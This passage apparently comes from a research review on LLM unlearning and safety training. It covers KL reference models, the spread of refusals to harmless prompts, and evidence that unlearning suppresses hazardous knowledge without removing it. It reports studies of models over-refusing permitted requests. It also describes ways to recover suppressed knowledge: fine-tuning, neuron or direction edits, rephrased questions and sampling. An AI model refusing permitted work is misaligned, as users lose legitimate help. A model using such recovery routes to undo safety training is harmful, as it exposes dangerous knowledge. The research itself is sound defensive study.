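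CATNIP removed far more of the target knowledge than NPO did in their tests, but it also lowered MMLU. It cut the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.7 while MMLU fell by 5 points, and the Harry Potter score from 40.0 to 2.3 while MMLU fell by 8. On biology, CATNIP lowered the target score to 28.4, slightly further than the 31.9 that RMU reached with retained data, but it left MMLU at 51.4, compared with 57.2 for RMU. Retained data still protected general knowledge better when a good method could use it.

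For CATNIP, leaving harmless text out of the forget set gave much of the protection that a retain set would otherwise have to provide. When Yang and colleagues replaced the full text of the Harry Potter books with 132 short questions and answers, CATNIP reduced the target score to 0.7 and MMLU fell by only 1.4 points. The books contain a great deal of ordinary English, and unlearning them penalises all of it, whereas a short answer contains little except the fact to be removed. NPO and SimNPO did not get the same benefit because they forgot much less with the short set.

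### Choosing the reference model

A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, so the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of data. Unlearning methods normally use the original model as the reference, but RULE (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) uses a model that has already learned to refuse.

RULE first fine-tunes the model to refuse questions about the person to be forgotten. It then applies reinforcement learning to those questions and to a *boundary set*, which another model writes by putting a different person into each question. A question about Stephen King might become one about J. K. Rowling. For the original questions, half of the reward depends on refusing and half on naming the person. For the boundary questions, half depends on not refusing and half on giving an answer similar to the original model's. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the model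 close to the fine-tuned model that refuses.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues claim that KL helps when the reference already behaves roughly as intended. The idea is sensible, since a penalty towards the original model would pull against the refusals. Their support for it is thin, however. It comes from a proof sketch in which the penalty is supposed to narrow the range of models that training can reach, and so improve generalisation. The bound they print is

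$$C_{\text{KL}} \le C\,\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}})\right]\right)$$

where $C$ measures the flexibility of the models available to training and the anchor is the reference model. As written, the bound gets tighter when the model moves *away* from the anchor, while the penalty keeps it close. Nor do their experiments include a version of RULE without KL, or one that uses the original model as the reference.

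The evidence for the boundary set is much better. When the researchers replaced it with questions about another person from the forget data, RULE's score on related knowledge fell from 73.7 to 23.6. The full method reduced target knowledge to 27.7, compared with 45.4 for NPO with KL, which retained slightly more related knowledge (77.6). RULE used about 12% as much forget data and 8% as much retain data as the other methods, which again suggests that a few well-chosen examples can replace many general ones.

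Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, found a different fault in using a fixed reference. Fine-tuning a model after unlearning can bring forgotten knowledge back, so some defences simulate this training in advance and teach the model to resist it. A KL penalty is meant to keep the rest of the model intact. But if it compares the model after simulated training with the reference model from before, it penalises everything useful the model learned from that training.

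Their solution is to give both models the same update. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights after unlearning, $E$ for the changes that the defence adds and $\Delta$ for the simulated update. The two possible penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+E+\Delta})\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D(\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+E+\Delta})\right]$$

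If the defence has changed nothing yet, $E$ is zero, and so is the second penalty. The first penalty is still positive whenever the update has altered the model's predictions on retained text. Its gradient pulls those predictions back to what they were, so it works against learning in general.

Both penalties were tested on a small Llama model that had unlearned TOFU authors through gradient ascent with a retain loss. The "recovered" columns give the score for forgotten knowledge after an attacker retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set. The "new task" columns give accuracy after the model had learned to classify news articles. Without any defence, the recovered score was 45.4 and the new task accuracy was 82.0.

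| Penalty weight | Recovered, fixed reference | New task, fixed reference | Recovered, matched reference | New task, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 81.4 | 42.9 | 82.6 |
| 1 | 23.9 | 78.9 | 25.0 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 74.4 | 11.3 | 84.6 |

With the fixed reference, a stronger penalty made the forgotten facts harder to recover but also made the model worse at learning something new. The matched reference made the facts nearly as hard to recover without impairing new learning. Scores on retained knowledge were almost identical under the two penalties, so testing only what the model already knew would not have revealed the difference. When the original unlearning loss was NPO, the full method also improved accuracy on the news task from 83.5 to 86.1 and the retention score from 87.3 to 89.6.

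Li, Tao and colleagues tested removing facts, not suppressing harmful responses, and their argument concerns training that follows unlearning. In a single run of NPO with a KL penalty, the model before unlearning is a reasonable reference for ordinary prompts, because its answers to them are not supposed to change. The argument would apply if a developer combined unlearning with other useful training, because a penalty towards the old model would then resist the improvements too, just as it restored the wrong answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

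## Why do models refuse harmless requests afterwards, and can retained data prevent it?

Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful prompts and, to a lesser extent, harmless prompts that resemble them. Ordinary conversations in the retain set do little to prevent this, because few of them look dangerous. Adding *borderline prompts*, which are harmless but look harmful, can help more, although the benefit may not extend to other kinds of borderline prompt.

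### How refusals spread

The question "How to kill a python process" is about stopping a computer program, but the word "kill" also appears in requests for help with violence. The refusal term rewards the model for refusing violent requests and does not penalise it for refusing this question. If the model relies on the same weights for both, training makes it more likely to refuse both.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, using only the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. Their measure, $K$, multiplies the gradients of the token scores after two prompts. Like the product of gradients for two responses, $K$ is large when the same weights affect the scores after both prompts, so training the model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

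Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. $K$ between harmful and borderline prompts was high throughout safety training and hardly changed. They also fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but Llama-3-8B refused 21% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused 34%.

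The shift towards refusal starts before the model visibly refuses anything. In the smallest model, the total probability of a list of stock refusals rose to about 10% for part of training, even after an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form.

NPO can make refusals of harmless requests more common. It makes the usual openings of harmful answers less likely. If it does the same after a borderline prompt, the lost probability shifts to other responses, and the refusal term has made refusal one of the more likely alternatives.

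### General scores do not reveal it

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested every model they trained on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The XSTest columns give the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1, XSTest | MMLU | MT-Bench | Mistral, XSTest | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0 | 67.8 | 6.74 | 2.8 | 59.7 | 5.53 |
| Refusal training | 4.4 | 67.7 | 6.76 | 5.6 | 59.4 | 5.53 |
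| DPO, large β | 8.8 | 68.0 | 6.90 | 17.6 | 58.9 | 5.64 |
| DPO, small β | 35.6 | 67.6 | 6.95 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 5.74 |
| RMU | 11.6 | 66.6 | 6.63 | 2.0 | 58.1 | 6.16 |
| Circuit Breaker | 5.2 | 68.1 | 6.79 | 10.0 | 59.7 | 6.18 |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6 | 67.4 | 6.78 | 7.2 | 58.9 | 5.55 |

Llama originally refused 10 safe prompts, but it refused 74 after Safe Unlearning and 89 after DPO with a small β. Its MMLU score barely changed, and the version that refused most had the highest MT-Bench score. MMLU's multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench's ordinary conversations include few prompts that a model might refuse, as does the retain set of 1,000 ordinary conversations.

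Refusal training and Safe Unlearning used the same refusals and retained conversations, and differed mainly in the NPO term. On Llama, adding that term accompanied a rise in over-refusal from 4.4% to 29.6%, while the refusal examples alone had almost no effect. On Mistral, adding it raised over-refusal only from 5.6% to 7.2%, a difference of four prompts. The study doesn't explain why the two models differ so much.

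Llama seems to have refused harmless requests more because of how the prompts looked than because of their subject. Missing knowledge was probably not the cause, since the model could still answer plainly innocent questions related to the harmful answers.

Circuit Breaker protected Llama from most attacks about as well as Safe Unlearning did, yet the model refused only three more safe prompts than it did without a defence. So suppressing harmful answers does not have to cause over-refusal. One likely reason is that Circuit Breaker has no refusal term, so it teaches the model no new refusals that could spread to harmless requests. But it often makes the model respond to harmful requests with nonsense, and if the same happens on borderline prompts, a count of refusals could miss it. On Mistral, Circuit Breaker also did slightly worse than Safe Unlearning.

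### Why DOOR's refusal rates look so high

Zhao, Cai and colleagues report an XSTest refusal rate of 0.409 for Llama-3-8B before their training, 0.407 after DOOR and 0.440 after W-DOOR. If these were rates of over-refusal, the original model would be refusing about two in five safe prompts.

The researchers appear to have also counted XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. The paper mentions 350 safe queries, but XSTest has only 250. No whole number of refusals out of 250 gives 0.409, and none out of 350 gives 0.407. All twelve reported rates fit a total of 450, the size of the whole benchmark. If so, the original model refused 184 prompts.

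A perfect model would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts and no safe ones, scoring 0.444. W-DOOR's 0.440 might therefore be nearly ideal, or it might combine many mistaken refusals with many harmful answers. Only the DPO model on Llama refused more than 200 prompts. It refused 205, so at least five of its refusals were mistaken. These rates can't be compared with the ones Zhang, Yang and colleagues found, and they don't show which of DOOR's competitors over-refuses most.

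*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) shows why safe and unsafe requests need separate scores. Its method made several models refuse unsafe XSTest requests far more often, but it also made the smaller models less willing to answer safe ones.

On Gemma, Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that the XSTest refusal rate tended to fall over ten passes through the training data, while prefilling attacks also became less successful. They conclude that longer training may help a model distinguish harmful prompts from borderline ones. Here too, it is unclear whether the rate includes unsafe prompts. If it does, part of the fall could come from the model no longer refusing some harmful requests. Its growing resistance to prefilling makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

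They also suggest how late refusals could cause over-refusal. DOOR places the opening of a harmful response before a refusal, and this opening can be so short that its words are harmless, such as "Here are some steps". The model then learns to switch to a refusal after words that also begin helpful answers. W-DOOR may make this worse because it puts extra weight on the words that turn a response towards refusal.

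### Would more ordinary data help?

*DualOptim+* treats safety training as unlearning, with 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set and 20,000 ordinary instructions as the retain set. It uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on both sets, with no NPO term. The paper is about the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

Optimisers such as AdamW keep a running average of past gradients. Developers usually add the forget and retain losses together and keep one average. They can also alternate between the losses, with either a shared average or two separate ones. DualOptim+ alternates and combines both kinds of average. It keeps a shared average $B$, which it updates with every gradient $g$, and for each loss a second average $\Delta$ of how that loss's gradients differ from $B$. For the forget loss, these are

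$$B \leftarrow \mu B + (1-\mu)\,g, \qquad \Delta_f \leftarrow \mu \Delta_f + (1-\mu)(g_f - B)$$

where $\mu$ sets how slowly the averages change. A step on the forget set uses $B + \Delta_f$, and a step on the retain set uses $B + \Delta_r$. (The full method corrects the averages for the first few steps and treats squared gradients in the same way.) When the two losses have the same average gradient, the $\Delta$ terms shrink to zero and DualOptim+ behaves as if it had one shared average.

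The researchers started from a Llama-3-8B model they had fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The safety column gives the average percentage of safe responses on four sets of harmful instructions, and the ability column gives the average score on five general tests.

| Training | Safety | General ability | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 46.4 | 30.6 | 0.40% |
| Losses added together | 96.5 | 31.7 | 28.00% |
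| Alternating, one average | 97.9 | 31.8 | 29.20% |
| Alternating, two averages | 97.6 | 31.6 | 30.27% |
| DualOptim+ | 97.4 | 32.8 | 28.13% |

The model refused one of 250 safe prompts before safety training and about 70 afterwards, whichever optimiser the researchers used. The paper presents DualOptim+ as mitigating exaggerated safety behaviour, but adding the losses together did just as well, and refusals differed by less than six prompts across all the optimisers. An optimiser can only balance the gradients it receives. If neither the forget set nor the retain set contains borderline prompts with helpful answers, no balance between them directly trains the model to answer such prompts.

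The retain set had ten ordinary instructions for every safety instruction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the same ratio, but after their refusal training Llama-3.1 refused only 4.4% of safe prompts. They trained on 100 refusals instead of 2,000, which suggests that the number of refusals may matter more than the ratio. Lu and colleagues used twenty ordinary instructions for each of their 1,000 refusals, and Llama-3-8B still refused 21% of safe prompts. The starting models and the length of training also differed between these studies, so the pattern is only suggestive.

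### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty computed on ordinary prompts affects the model's responses to borderline prompts only indirectly, through shared weights. The penalty can therefore stay near zero while the model refuses far more borderline prompts than before. Cross-entropy loss on ordinary answers has the same limitation.

If the retain set does include borderline prompts, the choice between the two losses becomes important. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer. Let $q$ be the probability of refusal under the reference model and $p$ the probability under the model in training. The push that lowers the refusal's score is

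$$\text{KL penalty: } p - q, \qquad \text{cross-entropy on a helpful answer: } p$$

This applies to the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument. Reversing the order changes the size of the gradient but not where it reaches zero, which is $p = q$. The cross-entropy gradient reaches zero only when the model never refuses the prompt.

Meanwhile, training on harmful prompts pushes the refusal's score up. If this push has a constant strength $s$ and the retain term has weight λ, the two forces balance at

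$$p_{\text{KL}} = q + \frac{s}{\lambda}, \qquad p_{\text{CE}} = \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

as long as these values are below 1. The table gives the result for $s/\lambda = 0.05$.

| Refusal probability, reference model | With KL penalty | With cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5% |
| 40% | 45% | 5% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

Real responses have many tokens and the push from the unlearning loss varies, so only the pattern matters. A KL penalty can prevent new mistaken refusals, but it also preserves the ones the reference model already made.

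A KL penalty on borderline prompts would preserve any excessive refusal the reference model already shows. This would be a small drawback for Llama-3.1 in the study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Without a defence, it refused only 10 of the 250 safe prompts, so at least 64 of the 74 refusals after Safe Unlearning were new. For a model that already refuses too much, the developer would need a different reference model or a different loss.

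Training with cross-entropy requires someone to write helpful answers. It also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If the retain set includes a prompt that should be refused, cross-entropy trains the model to help with it, while a KL penalty only preserves the reference model's behaviour.

A compromise is to sample responses from the reference model, throw away the refusals and apply cross-entropy to the rest. Averaged over many samples, this pulls the model towards a distribution that gives refusals no probability and gives each remaining response

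$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - q}$$

This is how the reference model would behave if it never refused the prompt. The method keeps the style of the reference model's answers and drops its mistaken refusals, but it fails if the model refuses every time.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the same borderline prompts with each loss. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on refusals they generated themselves, comes closest, because one variant adds a KL penalty on harmless responses. It reports 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest for Qwen3-8B, but that figure alone isn't enough to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the data.

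### Training on borderline prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite the original Circuit Breaker work as evidence that adding borderline prompts to safety training can greatly reduce over-refusal. But the publicly available Circuit Breaker model had XSTest in its retain set, as Zhao, Cai and colleagues note, so its XSTest score doesn't measure how it handles unfamiliar prompts.

Lu and colleagues ran a better test, though they did not use NPO. They added XSTest's 250 safe prompts to their mixture of ordinary instructions and refusals, then tested the resulting models on other benchmarks as well. One of these, OR-Bench, has 1,319 borderline prompts written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

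| Model | Test | Standard safety training | Borderline prompts added | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | XSTest | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| | OR-Bench | 28 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| | OR-Bench | 66 | 47 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | XSTest | 21 | 16 | 7 |
| | OR-Bench | 41 | 41 | 15 |

Adding the borderline prompts helped only modestly, even on XSTest, whose prompts the models had trained on. On OR-Bench, it helped one of the three models. The borderline prompts made up little more than 1% of the training data, and refusals outnumbered them four to one, so a larger share might have helped more.

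DCR (discernment via contrastive refinement) uses the same 250 prompts in a separate stage before standard safety training. This stage pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. The gradient overlap $K$ between the two kinds of prompt fell substantially, and so did over-refusal. This supports the proposed mechanism much more strongly than the earlier measurements, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect shrank. On the two larger models, responses to harmful prompts were about as safe as after standard training alone, and on the smallest they were safer. DCR also reduced general ability somewhat, with Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 45% to 39%.

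Another option is to change the refusals the model is trained on. Kim and Kim found that training on the explanation alone, without the words of refusal, reduced mistaken refusals while keeping safety comparable. If models refuse borderline prompts because they overgeneralise stock phrases such as "I can't help", removing those phrases from the training targets should reduce these refusals.

### Refusing only part of a topic

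A choice between refusing and answering is often too crude. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give biology and cybersecurity as examples of fields where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help someone cause harm. A developer may also want a model to refuse some requests about a subject and answer others.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with political persuasion. For example, they wanted Qwen3-8B to explain the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, but to refuse to write that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. They stress that where to draw this line is up to whoever deploys the model.

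The researchers used the model's own refusals as training data. They instructed it to refuse each harmful prompt and kept the response if a classifier labelled it a refusal. A single attempt failed on 20% of the prompts, possibly the hardest ones, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%. The researchers then trained the model with cross-entropy on the refusals and a KL penalty on harmless examples, with the reference model as the first argument of the KL divergence.

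Training on refusals alone raised the share of harmful political prompts that the model refused from 9% to 85%. Unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%, although all the training prompts were political. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Much of the apparent gain in general safety probably came from the model refusing more prompts, whether or not they were harmful. In a longer run that included 5,000 ordinary examples, the model refused only 13% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 18.5% of its responses on the general safety benchmarks were unsafe.

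Over-refusal also depended on where the retained answers came from. In one version of the training, XSTest over-refusal was 15.2% when the answers came from another dataset and 5.2% when Qwen had written them. In another version, the same change reduced it from 25.2% to 4.4%. This could be because a KL penalty acts at each position in the retained text, and a model's own answers resemble what it is likely to write in use. However, Qwen's answers had also been checked to make sure they were not refusals, which may account for some of the benefit. Unsafe responses also rose modestly with Qwen's answers. Repeating some runs with a different random seed changed XSTest rates by up to 8 points, so the 10-point reduction is less certain than the 20.8-point one.

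To teach models to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one asking for facts and the other for propaganda or manipulation. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut refusals of unseen harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The researchers repeated the comparison on two models, using a checked version of the harmless prompts and including ordinary examples in every run.

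| Model | Boundary prompts | Harmless half refused | Harmful half refused | XSTest over-refusal | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.0 | 90.6 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| | Yes | 4.6 | 87.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 82.0 | 85.3 | 18.0 | 45.5 |
| | Yes | 28.7 | 81.0 | 19.2 | 44.0 |

Without the boundary prompts, the DeepSeek model refused harmless political questions almost as often as harmful ones. Its XSTest score of 18% barely reflected this, so a developer who trains a model to refuse part of a topic needs to test it on harmless questions about that topic. The boundary prompts nearly eliminated the problem for Qwen and greatly reduced it for DeepSeek, but they did not improve XSTest scores.

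These results also show that a KL penalty on borderline prompts can work well. Qwen was a favourable case because it refused few harmless prompts before training and its original behaviour was worth preserving.

A different set of about 12,000 harmless prompts did reduce over-refusal on XSTest. It covered 18 kinds of alarming language, including violent figures of speech, words with a second meaning and questions about historical atrocities. The paper's main text reports that unsafe responses fell relative to training on refusals alone, but a figure caption reports that they rose. The caption is more plausible, since training on refusals alone had already brought unsafe responses close to zero.

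As training continued, the models often refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more harmful responses. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both to decide when to stop training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues did not find this trade-off with DOOR.

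## Is the harmful knowledge removed or only suppressed?

Most of the evidence points to suppression. After unlearning, a model can stop giving harmful answers but still hold the information needed to give them. How much this matters depends mainly on who controls the weights.

### Who needs removal

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can only send and receive text. If no prompt they can devise produces a harmful answer, suppression is enough, even though the information remains in the weights. People who download an open-weight model can inspect its internal states and train it further on anything they like, so suppression protects the public only until somebody undoes it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) matches each type of threat to the strength of unlearning it requires. Where attackers may have the model itself, the survey calls for true forgetting,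 "which no current method reliably provides".

Companies sometimes let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and developers often keep training their own models after unlearning. Either kind of training could unintentionally bring back suppressed knowledge.

### Why a low probability is weak evidence

Papers on unlearning for safety often treat a lower output score as proof that the knowledge is gone. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes its results on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as a trade-off between "hazardous-knowledge removal" and general ability. It measures removal by accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

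The problem is that an unlearning loss such as NPO depends only on the model's outputs, and many different changes to the weights can produce the same outputs. As described earlier, a token's score is the inner product of its vector $W_z$ with a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. Suppose unlearning leaves $h$ as it was and adds another vector $b$ just before the output. The score becomes

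$$\langle W_z,\, h + b \rangle = \langle W_z, h \rangle + \langle W_z, b \rangle$$

If the last term is −20 and the other tokens' scores stay the same, the odds of the token fall by a factor of about 485 million. The NPO loss is then close to zero, but the model still computes $h$ exactly as before, and anyone can recover the answer by subtracting $b$. NPO gives little further push at that point because its weight $W$ has shrunk. A retain term may favour this kind of solution, since it penalises changes to computations used for harmless text.

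Low probability or high perplexity on a listed harmful response means only that the model is unlikely to give that exact wording after that prompt. If a million wordings of an answer each have a probability of one in a billion, the model still gives one of them once in a thousand attempts on average.

Many tests would miss such an answer because they use *greedy decoding*, in which the software always picks the most likely token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Leak@$k$* measures how likely forgotten material is to reappear under this ordinary sampling, and reports that almost all existing unlearning methods fail the test, often after passing with greedy decoding. The arithmetic is simple. If a single response reveals the material with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent responses does so is

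$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, this is about 5% for 10 responses and 39% for 100.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

More direct evidence comes from the models' internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

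Each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, multiplied by how active the neuron is at that moment. One study compared neurons before and after unlearning to show how the training lowered the model's accuracy.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. In the usual test, a model chooses a letter from A to D, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

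Checking which letter a model chooses and checking which of the four answers it rates most probable can give different results, because choosing a letter also requires the model to connect the right answer with its label. Unlearning can break that connection while leaving the model's knowledge of the answer intact. The probability test isn't conclusive by itself either, since the correct answer may be rated most probable only because its wording is more natural.

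The researchers' interventions inside the models are stronger evidence that some of the knowledge remained. In several models, they returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. A few dozen neurons could hardly have contained the answers. In a companion study of how models store facts, deleting a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

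Removing a single direction of change from the internal state of models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction adds almost no information, so most of those answers must have survived in the rest of the model. The starting shares were below half, which suggests that these models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of the answers. If so, the count of 14 understates how often the knowledge was still there.

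NPO, SimNPO, gradient ascent and TAR (a method meant to resist later tampering) all worked by blocking the answer late in the model. The answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers and then be suppressed near the output. A group of neurons that respond to every kind of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with TAR. Their combined effect resembles the added vector $b$ in the example above. Because these neurons also respond to harmless text, they may partly explain why unlearning damages general knowledge, but the figures don't establish that.

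Other methods caused cybersecurity text to scramble the model's later computations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test belonged to this group, so choosing a method by its score on that test may favour hiding the knowledge over removing it.

The companion study gives some idea of what real removal would look like. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Without the fact, it answered from related knowledge it still had. The same study shows why removal is difficult. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promoted the word "John" both for a question about a security tool of that name and for one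 about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove the hazardous fact about the tool would also affect the harmless one about the Gospel.

### Recovery through changed questions

Attackers don't always need access to a model's internals. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the questions could recover facts that a model had supposedly forgotten. Microsoft Research publicised the results in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

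The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 fictional authors in TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods. Four of these, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's weights or internal representations. AltPO combines a penalty on the original answers with training on plausible alternatives. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged and add material to the prompt. Their forget quality fell almost to zero when the number of authors to forget rose from 2 to 20, so the researchers left them out of the recovery test.

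That test covered 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second model rewrote each question in eight different styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model judged how much of the original answer each attempt recovered. The table gives the share of attempts that the third model judged successful, and the forget quality, which is the standard TOFU score and has a maximum of 1.

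| Method | Forget quality | Recovered, all styles | Recovered, direct question | Recovered, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The model without unlearning scored 87.5%. NPO did better than the other three methods, but it lowered recovery by only about 15 points despite its high forget quality.

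These figures probably exaggerate how much the models remembered. An attempt counted as successful if the judge gave it a leakage score above 0.2 out of 1. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as recovered facts. In one of these, a SimNPO model had invented occupations for an author's parents, and the judge scored the answer 0.74.

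Such mistakes matter a great deal here because NPO tends to produce fluent answers that keep the form of the original but change the facts. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make the same mistake. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L as support for the judge, but ROUGE-L measures shared wording and has the same weakness.

A better baseline would be a model that had never seen the two authors, because it would show how often the judge counts a plausible guess as a recovered fact. The 87.5% comes from a model that knew the answers. The paper's main example of recovery could also be a guess. A SimNPO model correctly said that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model might guess from the surname.

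Some of the other recoveries are more convincing. An NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his writing. A model could not have guessed that sentence, so NPO had left at least some of the information in place.

Disguising the questions does not fully explain the difference between the two scores, because even the direct style, which is close to an ordinary question, recovered 77.5% from the NPO model by the judge's count. Forget quality compares the probabilities the NPO model gives to prepared right and wrong answers with those of a retrained model, and does not measure what the model writes. With only 40 questions, the statistical test behind it can also miss fairly large differences.

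Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered very little. Only 33 of 1,116 responses passed the threshold for a leak. The rate was highest in German, at 10% for every method, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Gupta and colleagues scored these responses with ROUGE-L instead of the judge. A correct answer in Japanese would share hardly any words with an English reference answer, so the low rates may partly reflect the measure.

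### Harmless training that brings knowledge back

Forgotten material can also return when someone trains the model for an unrelated, harmless purpose. Researchers call this *benign relearning*, and earlier work suggested that it happens mainly when the new data covers the same topic as the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues, who had found that unlearning can erase an answer's template faster than the name inside it, tested whether sentence form matters more than topic.

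Researchers used gradient ascent, NPO and an older method called SCRUB to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark. They then trained each resulting model on one of two harmless sets and tested whether it would again give an author's full name when asked a question that described the author. One set contained questions about other facts on the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other contained questions about the names of different authors, with sentences built like the forgotten ones.

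To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one sentence into another and compared that with the length of the longer sentence:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Identical sentences score 1. The set about different authors scored 0.45 on average against the forgotten questions and answers, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23.

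Training on the set with similar sentences restored more of the forgotten names under all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small amount of this training restored names, while even long training on other facts about the same authors restored none. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than NPO and gradient ascent did, but was much more vulnerable to relearning.

The set that restored the names did not contain them, which is strong evidence of suppression. The model could not have learned the names from that data, so they must still have been in its weights. The less effective set did contain the names, but mostly in questions that already supplied them, so it gave the model little practice in recalling them. The result also fits the earlier finding about templates. If unlearning mainly disrupts the sentence that leads up to a name, training on similar sentences can repair it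 and make the name available again.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had supported the topic explanation. Its related datasets differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the highest recovery along the way, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. On a Harry Potter task, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books. But that comparison used ROUGE-L, so some of the recovery may just be the model writing normal sentences again. The test with full names does not have this problem.

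Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning consistently reduced relearning. The main evidence is about the names of invented authors, so it is unclear whether paraphrasing would also help with harmful answers.

### Removing knowledge by design

Some researchers have tried to make removal possible by controlling where a model stores hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Training moves the hazardous knowledge into extra experts. The developer keeps the full model for authorised users and deletes those experts from the version it releases to the public.

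Deleting the experts works about as well as the strongest ordinary unlearning methods when the developer follows it with a light round of RMU. The need for that extra round suggests that some of the knowledge remains outside the deleted experts. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the full model before deleting the experts, and the resulting public version had the lowest WMDP score of the methods that left a usable model. Because the deletion came last, this score does not show whether the knowledge would return if somebody trained the public version further.

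Anthropic has worked with AE Studio on a similar method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds groups of neurons to every layer, one group for each category of knowledge that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. When the model learns from text in one of these categories, training updates only the matching group, which the developer can later remove. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

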